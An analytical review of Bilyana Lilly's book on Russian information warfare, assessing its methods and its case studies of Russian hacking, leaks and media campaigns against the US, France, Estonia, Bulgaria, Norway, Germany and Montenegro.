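# Bilyana Lilly's "Russian Information Warfare": Its Framework, Case Studies and Recommended Defenses

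## The book, its question and the Russian idea of information warfare

Russian military writers use the term "information warfare" for a confrontation between states that continues through peace and war and combines hacking, media messaging and other measures for political ends. Bilyana Lilly's *Russian Information Warfare: Assault on Democracies in the Cyber Wild West* (Naval Institute Press, September 2022) studies seven such campaigns, six against NATO members and one against a country in the process of joining. The book's subject is narrower than its title suggests. It covers hacking against political targets and Russia's other actions against the same country at the same time.

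Lilly grew up in Bulgaria and left at 19. In an interview with The Recursive, *Bilyana Lilly on How the War in Ukraine Will Affect Cybersecurity*, she recalls working on disarmament for Bulgaria's mission to the United Nations in Geneva and turning to the study of Russia because of the size of its nuclear arsenal. She got to know Russian officials, went to Russia several times to interview them, turned her Oxford thesis into a first book on missile defense, and moved to Washington in 2011. Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election struck her as familiar foreign policy doctrine, "just applied in cyberspace". The book accordingly covers Russian military thought before hacking.

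The book began as a doctoral dissertation at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, part of the American policy research institute where Lilly worked. RAND and the Smith Richardson Foundation, a private funder of policy research, paid for the work. Lilly did field research and attended seminars of the Russian General Staff, which plans Russia's military operations. In OODA Loop's podcast *Dr. Bilyana Lilly on Russian Information Warfare and Navigating Future Risks* (2024), she talks about a Russian military conference that top leaders attended. This access has some value, though what Russian officers say in front of foreigners is itself a kind of messaging.

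Lilly finished the book before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so her evidence does not include the war. The war still matters for reading the book, because its central doctrine concerns conflict short of open war.

### Conflict on a sliding scale

The Russian idea of information warfare starts from a view of conflict with no border between peace and war. Lilly describes a continuous scale on which states move toward one end or the other without ever quite reaching it. On this view, there is no point at which hostile measures become appropriate or ought to stop. Gavin Wilde, a Russia specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who reviewed three decades of Russian military writing in December 2022, finds the same idea in the Russian word *protivoborstvo*. The word, translated as "confrontation" or "struggle", implies an interaction that continues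 through periods of both cooperation and fighting.

In 2011, Russia's defense ministry defined information war, in the version that Wilde quotes, as a conflict between two or more states in "information space". The aims in the definition are to damage information systems and other critical structures, undermine political, economic and social systems, run mass psychological campaigns against a population, and force a state into decisions that suit its opponents. American analysts usually use "cyber warfare" to mean only the first of these.

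In Russian thinking, Wilde writes, cyber operations are therefore only one part of information warfare, and their purpose is as much psychological as technical. These operations steal from, alter or disrupt computer systems. Their psychological purpose helps to explain why fairly simple methods turn up so often in Lilly's cases. A distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Taking an election commission's site offline on voting day makes the commission look incompetent, even if the attack destroys nothing. Spear-phishing means sending deceptive messages, written for particular people, to obtain their passwords or access to their systems. In a hack-and-leak operation, attackers steal private documents and publish them for political effect, and the damage comes from the news coverage.

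Disinformation differs from leaks, since leaked documents can be genuine. It is content with fabricated information that someone deliberately creates and spreads, and Lilly counts such "deliberate falsification of events" among the main components of information warfare. Other channels in her account include religious and cultural institutions, nongovernmental organizations and public movements that take foreign money. The attacker also plants provocateurs among already disillusioned people.

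According to Wilde, information warfare in Russia's military doctrine of February 2010 prepares the political ground before a conflict and then helps win a favorable response abroad to the use of force. Some Russian officers give it a larger role. Lilly quotes Colonel-General Andrei Kartapolov, then head of the General Staff's main operations directorate, who said in April 2015 that war used to be 80 percent combat and 20 percent propaganda, while information warfare makes up 90 percent of the activity in today's wars. Nobody measures war this way, and Russia's conduct in Ukraine since 2022 fits the remark badly. In *Enemy at the Gates*, a study of Russian strategic culture, Vidal (2023) argues more soberly that Russian thinkers treat information as a critical tool but subordinate it to a wider strategy that also includes military force.

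### The view from Moscow

Lilly also writes in her first chapter that Russia's leaders believe they are under attack from the West. In her account, they regard the bombing of Yugoslavia, the invasion of Afghanistan, the wars in Iraq and the operation in Libya as illegitimate, American-led attempts at regime change. They also think the West is militarily stronger, and conclude that they may use asymmetric methods, meaning indirect ones that avoid a direct contest of strength. Their list of grievances leaves out much of the context, including that the Afghan war followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that the first Gulf War followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But whether their belief is fair matters less for explaining Russian behavior than that they hold it.

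There is plenty of evidence that they do hold it. Wilde and Sherman (2023), in *No Water's Edge*, trace it through the post-Soviet years. Emil Pain, a former adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, later wrote that Russia's armed forces came out of the first war in Chechnya, in the mid-1990s, convinced that the Chechens had beaten them in the contest over information. In its Information Security Doctrine of 2000, the government named other states' "information war concepts" as an external threat. In the West, "information security" means keeping data and networks safe. Russian officials also use it for the state's control over information flows and public opinion, so they can treat an unwelcome news report as a breach. After popular revolutions in former Soviet states, the Arab Spring, and the protests of 2011 and 2012 on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square, Moscow had, according to Wilde, ruled out the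 possibility of public discontent arising anywhere without high-level direction from abroad.

Russian doctrine is an awkward guide to Russian conduct because the texts mostly discuss information warfare as something that others do to Russia. Wilde notes that Russian doctrinal writers typically mention offensive cyber capabilities to accuse the United States and its allies. Lilly has argued that the United States would have been better prepared for 2016 if it had paid more attention to Russian military doctrine. Her argument holds only if Russia does to others what it says others do to it. Russia's record since 2007 makes this a reasonable assumption, but the doctrine alone does not establish it.

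### Who does the hacking

*Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (Sherman, 2025) describes the three agencies that carry out most of the Russian state's offensive cyber operations. The Federal Security Service (FSB) is mainly a domestic security agency but also hacks foreign targets. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, has a reputation for sabotage and assassination, and its hackers are similarly bold. They include Unit 26165, which security researchers call Fancy Bear or APT28, and Unit 74455, or Sandworm, which investigators have tied to many destructive attacks. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for a hacking group that researchers track over time.) The GRU's Unit 54777 handles psychological operations. The Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), whose hackers are known as Cozy Bear or APT29, prefers quiet espionage.

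The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding Russia's Cyber Strategy* cites a paper in which Lilly and Joe Cheravitch describe how the lead in cyber operations gradually passed from the FSB to the GRU, which brought "a culture of aggression and recklessness" with it. This shift made Russian operations more visible.

No central command directs all this. Russia tried to set one up in the 2010s and ended with a body of Information Operations Troops whose authority experts still dispute. According to Sherman, the agencies compete more than they cooperate. In 2016, hackers from the GRU and the SVR both broke into the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and it remains unclear whether either group knew about the other. Criminals, contractors and self-appointed patriotic hackers also operate around the agencies, and the state variously hires, encourages,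 coerces or ignores them. CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees some informal integration at the working level, because the agencies depend so heavily on the private sector for training, recruits and technology.

### How single is the "single strategic playbook"?

According to the publisher's summary of Lilly's book, Russian scholars and doctrine group all these activities into "a single strategic playbook". Wilde and Sherman dispute this, writing that there has been "no single, cohesive doctrine for information warfare" since Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999. Instead, the government has issued a series of overlapping security doctrines, foreign policy concepts and military doctrines. NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications, names five such documents from 2014 to 2016 and also lists the writings of military thinkers.

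Their second objection is more serious. Wilde and Sherman argue that Russia's information war is mainly meant to keep the regime safe at home, and that it is "as much a counterinsurgency as an expeditionary strategy". Analysts who treat the West as the main target risk flattering Moscow about its power. If Wilde and Sherman are right, a campaign abroad may stem partly from the Kremlin's domestic worries, which would be hard to detect by comparing target countries. Sherman, writing alone in 2025, adds that the idea that the Kremlin controls every hacker is a "useful fiction" for the Kremlin, because it makes muddle and rivalry look like strategy.

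Still, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Wilde and Sherman themselves find a comprehensive view of information running through the separate documents. Wilde writes that Moscow had a "relatively unified theory" of information war in the years after the 2008 war with Georgia, and that the disunity lay in the organizations that were supposed to apply it. Vidal calls the Russian strategic tradition "not monolithic", yet sees a good deal of continuity from the tsars to Putin. "Playbook" is a fair word for a common stock of ideas and methods, but it is misleading if it suggests a plan that one headquarters draws up and the agencies carry out. In the case studies, therefore, finding a hack, a protest and a smear campaign in the same month does not prove that anyone planned them together.

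### The question and the choice of cases

Lilly mainly asks when Russia uses each type of cyber operation against the political infrastructure of NATO members and invited members, and what other military and non-military measures it combines with them. She defines political infrastructure as the computer systems of politicians, parties, legislatures and election bodies, and adds organizations in the information sphere. She also asks what Russia was trying to achieve in each country and how far it succeeded. She uses the answers to recommend changes in US policy. Her tools are a small-sample comparison method (qualitative comparative analysis), a heat map of targets (the Hack Map) and a timeline chart (CHAOS).

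A campaign had to meet three conditions to be included in the book. The hackers had to have targeted political infrastructure in a NATO member or a country invited to join. The operation had to be publicly attributed to a group linked to the Russian state, and open sources had to contain enough evidence to reconstruct what happened. Lilly's seven cases are Estonia in 2007, Bulgaria in 2015, the United States in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, Norway in 2016, Montenegro from 2016, France in the 2017 presidential election, and Germany, where hackers broke into the parliament, the Bundestag, in 2015.

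The condition about attribution uses a word that covers two different acts. In technical attribution, investigators compare the malicious software, servers and web addresses from one break-in with those from earlier ones and look for a match. Russian hackers have made this easier by reusing malware from one operation to the next. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, they also rent servers under false identities, and the throwaway email accounts and phone numbers behind those identities often lead back to the same few disreputable providers.

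Political attribution is a government's decision to name the culprit in public. A government may stay silent even when it is quite sure who was responsible. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Book Review* points out that intelligence agencies do not want to expose their sources and methods, and that political leaders may fear harming diplomacy. It also complains that news organizations, held to journalistic standards of proof, resort to phrases about gangs with possible Kremlin connections. The public record of Russian hacking therefore depends on both what investigators could find out and what governments were willing to say.

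Lilly's selection rules limit her to that public record. They exclude operations known only to the intelligence services, operations that no one has publicly attributed to Russia even where Russian involvement seems likely (an omission that at least one reviewer regretted), and operations with too little documentation. Other researchers can therefore check her evidence, but the patterns she finds come only from campaigns that Russia failed to hide or did not care to hide, and her cases probably overrepresent conspicuous operations. The GRU's break-ins often drew attention at once, and were meant to. The SVR's compromise of SolarWinds, a software company whose tainted update reached roughly 18,000 customers, went unnoticed for at least nine months, and the hackers exploited only a small fraction of the systems they could have entered. A similarly careful operation against a political party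 might never come to light, so it could not be included in the book.

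## How the book analyzes a campaign, with the US and French elections as examples

Lilly uses qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to look for circumstances that accompany a particular type of cyber operation. She uses the Hack Map to compare what the hackers targeted in each country, and CHAOS to lay out a single campaign day by day.

### Comparing seven cases with QCA

Social scientists use QCA when they have too few cases for statistics but want something stricter than a narrative comparison. The researcher records each case as a row, with a 1 for each condition that is present, a 0 for each that is absent, and a column for the outcome. The researcher then compares rows that share an outcome. If two of these rows differ in only one condition, the outcome occurred with and without it, so the researcher drops that condition. Repeating this step leaves the shortest combinations of conditions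 that go with the outcome.

In a hypothetical example, two campaigns end in a leak. Both take place in a NATO member during an election, but Russia moves troops during only one. Because a leak occurs with or without troop movements, the analysis removes that condition and keeps "NATO member with an election."

Lilly considers economic, political, social and military conditions, along with the country's NATO status and geopolitical legacy. Estonia, once a Soviet republic, and Bulgaria, once a Soviet ally, differ in legacy from founding members of NATO such as France and Norway. The outcome is the type of cyber operation, such as a DDoS attack or a hack-and-leak.

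Seven cases are very few for this. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible combinations, so six conditions allow 64 and ten allow 1,024. With ten conditions, seven cases can cover at most seven combinations, less than 1 percent, and leave no evidence about the rest.

With so few cases, some patterns will also fit perfectly by chance. Suppose that three of the seven campaigns involved a leak, and that a researcher filled in ten conditions by tossing a coin. There are 180 ways to combine two of the conditions, counting the presence or absence of each. The chance that a given combination holds in all three leak cases and in none of the other four is (1/4)³ × (3/4)⁴, or about 0.5 percent. Across 180 combinations, the researcher should expect an average of 0.9 perfect fits. Lilly's patterns deserve more trust than these because she chose her conditions from knowledge of Russia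 and its neighbors. The trust has to come from that knowledge, since a perfect fit across seven cases can easily arise by chance.

A more serious limit is that Lilly selected only countries that Russian hackers had attacked. Her comparison of the seven can suggest when Russia prefers one type of attack to another, but it cannot show what triggers an attack. She would also need to study countries that Russia did not attack in similar circumstances. Even if all seven had quarreled with Moscow shortly before they were attacked, many countries that suffered no attack might have done the same.

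Lilly claims only that her patterns could help to develop a theory, which is about as much as seven cases can support.

### What the hackers went after

The Hack Map is a heat map, a grid in which color marks where activity concentrates. Lilly enters the known targets in each case to show which kinds of political infrastructure Russian hackers favor and how their choices vary by country.

Lilly takes her idea of political infrastructure from Herpig's *Cyber Operations* (2017), a German think tank's comparison of the break-ins at the Bundestag and the Democratic National Committee (DNC). Herpig includes cloud accounts, mentions government agencies, national security think tanks and courts as possible additions, and leaves propaganda out of the analysis.

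Lilly sorts the targets into three groups. Electoral infrastructure is used to run the vote itself and includes voter rolls and election commissions' systems. Facilitating infrastructure belongs to political organizations such as parties and campaigns. The information sphere includes organizations that inform the public. This grouping is useful because it separates a hack that could disrupt a vote count from one that could embarrass a candidate.

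*Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a joint assessment by several US intelligence agencies published by the National Intelligence Council, makes a similar distinction. It reserves "election interference" for efforts aimed at the technical side of an election, such as voter registration and vote counting, and uses "influence" for everything else a foreign state does to sway an election.

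The map is weaker at showing how far an intrusion went and what it was for. In 2020, Russian hackers broke into some US state and local government networks and took some voter data. The National Intelligence Council judged that the break-ins were probably part of a broader campaign against dozens of American and foreign organizations and probably had little to do with the election, but on a map of targets they look like an attack on electoral infrastructure. The council also counted thousands of failed or low-level attempts by various parties to get into state and county networks, and called such attempts common. Anyone who colors in the square for 2020 has to decide which of these break-ins and attempts to include, and the finished map doesn't show that decision.

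### The rows of the CHAOS chart

CHAOS stands for Cyber, Hype and Associated OperationS. Lilly (2020) published the CHAOS chart in *Bringing order through CHAOS* on November 2, 2020, the day before the US presidential election and almost two years before the book. All the chart's rows share one timeline.

| Row | What Lilly enters |
|---|---|
| Cyber | The main known stages of the most effective cyber operation or operations, in order of date |
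| Hype | A daily count of articles about the main candidates or parties in Russian state media available in the target country |
| Political | Acts of Russian government representatives, such as official visits and speeches by senior leaders |
| Economic | Acts of commercial or state-owned businesses, such as canceling goods and services to the country |
| Social | Acts that a government probably supports but people outside government carry out, such as protests, and leaks that help Russia without proven Russian backing |
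| Military | Acts of the Russian armed forces, such as deployments |
| Mitigation policies | What the targeted state does to counter the campaign |
| Relevant events | Summits, elections and other events that Russia did not organize but that could affect its decisions |

The bottom two rows of the chart add events besides Russia's own actions that may help explain what Russia did or how well it worked. If Sputnik, a Russian state news service, publishes twice as much during a summit, the summit may be the reason. If a leak has little effect a week after a government warned newspapers about it, the warning may have helped. The chart shows such events side by side, but the reader still has to work out whether one caused the other.

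The social row is the least reliable. It includes leaks "without proven support from the Russian state" on the grounds that they clearly serve Russia's objectives. A chart of Russia's campaign can therefore include things Russia did not do, and each one makes the campaign look more coordinated. Marking unproven items separately would fix this.

Lilly uses overt media for the hype row because the data is better than for trolls (paid commentators who hide whom they work for) and bots (automated accounts), the better-known part of Russian propaganda. Social media companies released detailed databases of Russian activity around the 2016 US election, but researchers would struggle to compile anything similar for Bulgaria or Montenegro. Articles in state media are public and dated, nobody disputes who pays for them, and researchers can count them the same way in every country.

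The count leaves out everything Russia spreads covertly, and it measures how much Russia publishes, which may bear little relation to how many people read it. Lilly seems to have since loosened her definition of "Hype". ExtraHop's *A Crash Course in Russian Information Warfare* (2024), a security company's account of one of her talks, includes troll farms in that category. Including them gives a fuller picture of Russian messaging but brings back the gaps in the data that the original rule avoided.

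### The 2016 US election

The cyber row for 2016 covers the break-in at the DNC, which Lilly treats as the main successful operation. Herpig describes the methods as technically simple but effective. The hackers obtained many sensitive emails and got into the DNC's main network and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives.

In Lilly's account, as ExtraHop reports it, the hackers held the material back so that its release would coincide with a media campaign during the Democratic National Convention in July. The party's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned. In 2018, the United States indicted 12 GRU officers over the hack.

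For the hype row, Lilly counted Sputnik's articles about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and marked those that used information from the DNC leak. Coverage rose markedly in the month before the vote and was critical of Clinton and favorable to Trump. A large portion of the articles in October and early November referred to the leaked documents. The chart is most useful here because it connects the theft in one row with the use of the stolen documents in another, months later.

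The journalist Michael Crowley, who followed Sputnik and the Russian broadcaster RT at the time, formed a similar impression of their slant. He told PBS that the main theme was hostility to Clinton, and that pro-Trump content increasingly appeared as well.

After the election, Sputnik's coverage of the two candidates increased again, and some articles portrayed Clinton as a weak candidate who lacked her own party's support. Lilly thinks this fits a doctrine that treats information warfare as continuous. By 2024, according to ExtraHop, she had concluded that the rise in protests and inflammatory coverage after the vote helped reveal Russia's ultimate goal, which was to make democracy impossible in the United States rather than to put a particular person in the White House.

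### The 2017 French election

The French campaign involved forged documents as well as a hack. On May 3, 2017, four days before the runoff between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, someone posted documents suggesting that Macron had a secret bank account in the Cayman Islands. According to the BBC's *Macron Leaks*, they appeared on /pol/, a political board of the anonymous forum 4chan, from a Latvian internet address that was probably a disguise. Lilly writes that they were released two hours before the candidates' final televised debate. Macron's movement, En Marche, called the documents fake and filed a lawsuit. The story spread on social media before others debunked it.

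The real theft came to light on Friday, May 5. In *The Macron Leaks Operation*, French defense researcher Jeangène Vilmer (2019) puts the leak at 15 gigabytes, including 21,075 emails. The files appeared only hours before France's compulsory news blackout for the election weekend, which DW notes began at midnight. According to the Atlantic Council's *How to weather a hack*, they mixed faked memos with genuine but unimportant correspondence. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* adds that right-wing commentators such as the American Jack Posobiec helped publicize them. Macron won the election by 32 points.

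Lilly wrote in 2020 that Russian actors "likely" began the cyber operations against Macron and that Russia's part in the leaks was less clear than in the American case. The evidence is stronger than her wording suggests. The US indicted GRU officers over the hacking and leaking in October 2020, shortly before her article appeared, and the French government publicly blamed the GRU in April 2025. Neither the indictment nor the French statement establishes who forged the bank documents or whether Moscow was involved with the American groups, some of them white supremacist, that spread the leak. Those items belong in the chart's insecure social row.

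Sputnik's French service was markedly negative about Macron and positive about Le Pen, yet the leaks were only a small part of its coverage. Lilly attributes this partly to strong media ethics in France and to government policies against such reporting. Restraint probably did matter among French newspapers. *The Macron Leaks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Macron's campaign cast doubt on the whole collection within hours. Journalists kept covering the story over the following days but shifted their focus from the documents to the attack. They had little choice, since nobody could have sorted the genuine documents from the fakes in the time available.

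Media ethics is a less convincing explanation for Sputnik's coverage, since Sputnik was openly hostile to Macron. Timing explains more. The DNC material was public for over three months before Americans voted, and Sputnik drew on it most heavily at the end. The French leak was public for less than two days before the vote, and the blackout covered most of that time. Comparing the two elections therefore cannot separate the effect of French restraint from the effect of the leakers' decision to publish so late.

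### Coverage after the vote

Lilly found that in France, as in the United States, Sputnik wrote more about the two candidates after the election than before it. She takes both increases as signs that the Russian campaign continued past election day, but newspapers everywhere write more about a politician who has just won. The French figures also spiked on the day of each voting round and the two days after, when any newsroom would be busiest.

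Lilly could address this by counting the same names over the same dates in an outlet that Russia does not control, and comparing the two increases. If Sputnik went from 20 articles a day to 30 while the other outlet went from 40 to 60, both rose by half, and the increase is not specific to Russian media. If the other outlet stayed at 40, the increase at Sputnik would be a finding. A foreign public broadcaster would be a fairer comparison than an American newspaper, which has a presidential transition to cover. Lilly's 2020 analysis compares Sputnik only with itself, so the increases are not evidence of a Russian strategy.

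The content of Sputnik's articles is better evidence than their number. After Macron's victory, Sputnik ran articles about low turnout, damaged and stolen ballots, and protests against the result, which Lilly reads as an attempt to make the French distrust their election. This reading is plausible, although turnout in the runoff was the lowest since 1969 and other outlets reported it too. Here too, the most useful figure would be the share of such stories in Sputnik compared with the share in other outlets.

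According to the National Intelligence Council, Moscow had plans in 2016 to discredit an incoming Clinton administration and scrapped them once Trump had won. If so, Russia's behavior after an election depends on who wins. But Lilly's count rose both after Trump's victory, which Russia wanted, and after Macron's, which it did not. We therefore can't use it to distinguish a campaign against the result from ordinary interest in a new president.

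### The forecast for 2020

On November 2, 2020, Lilly also used CHAOS to forecast that Americans would probably see more negative coverage from Russian media after the election, especially on divisive topics. Forecasting is a fairer test of CHAOS than fitting it to past cases. Lilly also predicted that if Joe Biden won, Russian media would probably dispute the legitimacy of the result, as they had in France after their favored candidate lost.

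After Biden won, Russian online influence actors kept questioning the results and disparaging Biden and the Democratic Party, according to a March 2021 National Intelligence Council assessment based on information available through the end of December 2020. Lilly was right about the message, but it is unclear whether she was right about the volume, because the assessment describes themes without counting articles before and after the vote.

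The forecast was also fairly safe, because Lilly noted that such stories were already appearing in Russian media. During the campaign, Russian actors had attacked mail-in voting, accused the Democrats of fraud and repeated Trump's messages about the results. A reader could have predicted more of the same without a CHAOS chart. The French case added the condition that Russia disputes a result when its preferred candidate loses, which agrees with the US intelligence account of the abandoned plans of 2016. This rule is better than the general claim that information warfare never stops, because Russian silence after an unwelcome result would be evidence against the rule.

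A count of Sputnik articles would miss much of the 2020 campaign, as the rest of the assessment shows. The campaign mainly promoted a story about corrupt ties between Biden's family and Ukraine, which Russian intelligence passed through intermediaries to American officials and media. One intermediary, the Ukrainian legislator Andriy Derkach, released audio recordings four times during the year. He and others also helped produce a documentary that an American television network broadcast in January 2020. The Russian troll farm once known as the Internet Research Agency set up short-lived operations in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria, where local people wrote about American politics without knowing who they were working for.

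Derkach doesn't fit neatly into the chart's other rows either, because the political row is for representatives of the Russian government, the social row is for people outside government, and he sat in another country's parliament. Lilly had warned that Russia might use forged leaks instead of a large hack-and-leak operation, and the recordings come close to that. The GRU had sent phishing messages to subsidiaries of Burisma, a Ukrainian company that figured in the allegations against Biden's family. US intelligence thought that Russia's hackers had probably gathered at least some material in this period that Russia could have released.

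## The campaigns in Estonia, Bulgaria, Norway, Germany and Montenegro, and how well Russia's methods worked

The evidence tying the other five campaigns to Moscow varies greatly in strength. Prosecutors in Germany have accused a GRU officer of hacking the German parliament, while the case against the Russian state in Estonia is still mostly circumstantial. In Montenegro, prosecutors lost the trial over an alleged coup plot that Lilly presents as Russian.

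### Estonia, 2007

In late April 2007, the Estonian government moved a bronze statue of a Soviet soldier from the center of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many of the country's Russian speakers saw the statue as a tribute to the defeat of Nazi Germany, while many other Estonians saw it as a monument to Soviet occupation. Two nights of rioting followed, and one man died. Lilly treats the statue's removal as the trigger for what she calls "Web War I".

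DDoS attacks came in waves over about three weeks. At first, volunteers followed instructions from Russian-language forums and attacked government websites more or less by hand. Later, attackers used botnets, networks of hijacked computers that generate far more traffic. They hit the parliament, ministries, newspapers and banks, and the attacks peaked around May 9, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War. Meanwhile, members of Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, besieged the Estonian embassy in Moscow, and Russia cut rail shipments of oil products through Estonia, citing track repairs.

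Russia refused to help with the Estonian investigation, and an Estonian court convicted only one person, a local student, who was fined. Within months of the attacks, Estonia's defense minister conceded that he could not prove the Kremlin had directed them. In 2009, a Nashi activist said he had taken part. The case therefore fits Lilly's rule about public attribution only loosely, mainly through Nashi's ties to the Kremlin.

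The statue stayed in the cemetery, the websites came back online, and NATO opened a cyber defense research center in Tallinn the next year. Moscow failed if it wanted to reverse the decision to move the statue. It may instead have wanted to punish Estonia, in which case the lost rail trade probably did more harm than the cyberattacks.

### Bulgaria, 2015

Bulgaria belongs to NATO and the European Union but has close historical ties to Russia, which is why Lilly's chapter title includes the phrase "Trojan horse". Relations had soured by 2015, after Bulgaria applied EU sanctions over Crimea and stopped work on South Stream, a Russian gas pipeline.

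On October 25, 2015, during local elections and a referendum on electronic voting, a DDoS attack took down the website of Bulgaria's election commission. It did not affect the count, because Bulgarians voted on paper. President Rosen Plevneliev later said that Russia was very probably responsible. Lilly raises the possibility that the attack was practice for larger operations. The timing gives this some support, since a party's emails were stolen and leaked in the United States a few months later, but that takes different skills from flooding a website.

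The chapter also covers violence, including the April 2015 poisoning of Emilian Gebrev, a Bulgarian arms dealer, who survived. In 2020, prosecutors charged three Russians. Several Bulgarian arms depots had also blown up over the years. Lilly is more careful about blaming Russia for these explosions, and the publisher's summary lists "perhaps even explosions" among Russia's methods.

Evidence on the explosions has since grown. The Insider's *Inside an infamous Russian spy unit's first bombing in NATO* uses travel records and leaked correspondence to link GRU Unit 29155, a sabotage and assassination team, to an attack at Lovnidol. It says the unit destroyed a depot there in November 2011 that held artillery bound for Georgia. The investigative journalist Christo Grozev told Bulgarian National Radio that the same unit was behind explosions in Bulgaria and at two Czech depots in 2014.

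This supports Lilly's suspicion about who blew up the depots but weakens the link to the election. The Lovnidol explosion came four years before the DDoS attack and was probably meant to keep weapons from Georgia. Roman Dobrokhotov, editor of The Insider, told the Bulgarian news site Novinite that Unit 29155's own hackers did not attack Bulgarian targets. A different GRU unit could still have attacked the election commission. In that case, separate teams with separate jobs carried out the poisoning and the DDoS attack, and no public evidence connects their plans.

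### Norway, 2016

No single event in Norway provoked Russia the way the statue's relocation did in Estonia. Norway had joined the sanctions over Crimea, and in October 2016 it agreed to host about 330 US Marines. Frants Klintsevich, a senior Russian legislator, warned that Norway could now be added to the list of targets for Russia's strategic weapons. Russia later refused visas to two Norwegian members of parliament.

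In early 2017, Norway's security police announced that the SVR's hackers, APT29, had sent spear-phishing messages to nine email accounts. The targets included the Labor Party, the foreign ministry and the security police themselves. No leak followed. This looks like ordinary espionage, but outsiders would probably struggle to distinguish it from preparation for a leak.

In her chapter title, Lilly describes Norway as the place "where Sputnik crashed and burned". Sputnik had opened a Norwegian-language service in 2015 and closed it within a year, so by the time of the phishing it had lost its most direct way to reach Norwegians. The Marines arrived on schedule in January 2017, and Norway later agreed to host about twice as many.

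### Germany, 2015–2017

Germany led Europe's response to Russia's war in eastern Ukraine. In spring 2015, hackers got into the Bundestag's network using emails that appeared to come from the United Nations. They copied about 16 gigabytes of data, and the parliament had to shut the network down for several days to rebuild it. The attribution to Russia is among the firmest in the book. In 2020, German prosecutors obtained an arrest warrant for Dmitry Badin, an officer of the GRU's Unit 26165, and the EU imposed sanctions on him.

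Many German officials expected a leak before the parliamentary election of September 2017, but no large one came. The public evidence does not establish why. The hackers may have found nothing useful, or Moscow may have feared the consequences after the outcry in the United States.

The "Lisa case" was a media campaign that involved no hacking. In January 2016, a 13-year-old girl from a Russian-German family in Berlin disappeared for about 30 hours and then, frightened, made up a story that migrants had abducted and assaulted her. Police used phone data to establish that she had spent the night with an acquaintance. Russian state television kept spreading the story after the police had denied it, Russian-speaking Germans protested outside the chancellery, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, accused the German authorities of a cover-up.

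Lilly's chapter title also refers to Russia "aiding AfD", the anti-immigration Alternative for Germany. The party entered the Bundestag for the first time in 2017, with 12.6 percent of the vote. Germany had taken in about a million asylum seekers in 2015, which alone could explain much of the party's rise, and nobody has shown how much Russian coverage added to it.

### Montenegro: the campaign against NATO membership

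NATO invited Montenegro, a country of about 620,000 people, to join on December 2, 2015. Montenegrins elected a new parliament on October 16, 2016. Prime Minister Milo Djukanović campaigned for membership, and the Democratic Front, a pro-Russian alliance, opposed it.

Sputnik's Serbian service could reach almost everyone in Montenegro without a separate edition, an advantage Russian media lacked in Norway. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian state-sponsored media outlet Sputnik launches disinformation campaign*, Sputnik became a leading news source in Serbia after the Tanjug news agency closed in November 2015. During protests in the region that autumn, Sputnik published stories accusing the West of promoting instability.

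Garcevic (2017), a former Montenegrin ambassador to NATO, told the US Congress that the Russian campaign was especially intense in the months before the invitation to join NATO and around the election. It used different messages for Montenegrins and foreigners. Garcevic was not a neutral observer, since he had worked for Montenegro's NATO membership, but his dates are easy to check against Sputnik's output.

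DDoS attacks hit Montenegrin websites on election day and again in February 2017, after the new prime minister, Duško Marković, condemned foreign opposition to NATO membership. The security company FireEye also found spear-phishing aimed at the government. It judged that the activity resembled earlier work by APT28, a GRU group, and was "likely" part of that group's continued interest in NATO, according to IBTimes UK's *What are Fancy Bear hackers up to now?*. The phishing is better evidence of Russian involvement than the DDoS attacks, which almost anyone could launch with a rented botnet.

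Russia also applied economic pressure and banned wine from Montenegro's largest producer in April 2017. Montenegro joined NATO on June 5.

### The coup trial

On election day, Montenegrin police arrested a group of Serbian citizens, including Bratislav Dikić, a retired police commander. Prosecutors alleged that the group had planned to force its way into parliament, proclaim a Democratic Front victory and kill Djukanović. They said two Russians, Eduard Shishmakov and Vladimir Popov, had organized and paid for the plot. The Russian government denied involvement.

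The public evidence was thin at first. According to LSE's *Russia ups its game in the Balkans*, what outsiders knew came from the prosecutor's statements, two British newspapers and remarks by Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary. Serbia's prime minister, Aleksandar Vučić, gave the case some support by saying that his police had found uniforms and €120,000 in connection with a plan for illegal acts in Montenegro. Vučić had good relations with Moscow and little reason to help Djukanović.

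In May 2019, the High Court in Podgorica convicted all 13 defendants and sentenced them to a total of nearly 70 years in prison. It tried the two Russians in absentia and sentenced them to 15 and 12 years, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. The Democratic Front's leaders, Andrija Mandić and Milan Knežević, received five years each, according to ANSA-AFP's *Montenegro court acquits politicians over 'coup' plot*.

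The Court of Appeal annulled the convictions on February 5, 2021, citing "significant violations of criminal procedure", and ordered a retrial. By then, Djukanović's Democratic Party of Socialists had lost power after about three decades.

On July 12, 2024, the High Court acquitted all the defendants. Judge Zoran Radović said that a conviction requires certainty about the facts and that there was none. According to RFE/RL, he said that the weapons for the alleged attack "never entered Montenegro" and that the equipment for breaking into parliament didn't either. He also said that prosecutors had not proved that the attackers were supposed to shoot at police.

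The Special State Prosecutor's Office appealed, arguing that the lower court had broken procedure and got the facts wrong. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments and upheld all 13 acquittals, as MINA's *Acquittals confirmed in Coup case* reports. SRNA's *Tried to Politically Eliminate Mandić and Knežević Through Courts* (2026) dates the news to February 20, 2026. HRA, a Montenegrin human rights group, quotes the judges in its *Newsletter 17* (2026) as writing that the lower court had examined all the relevant evidence and rightly concluded that the proceedings did not prove the charges.

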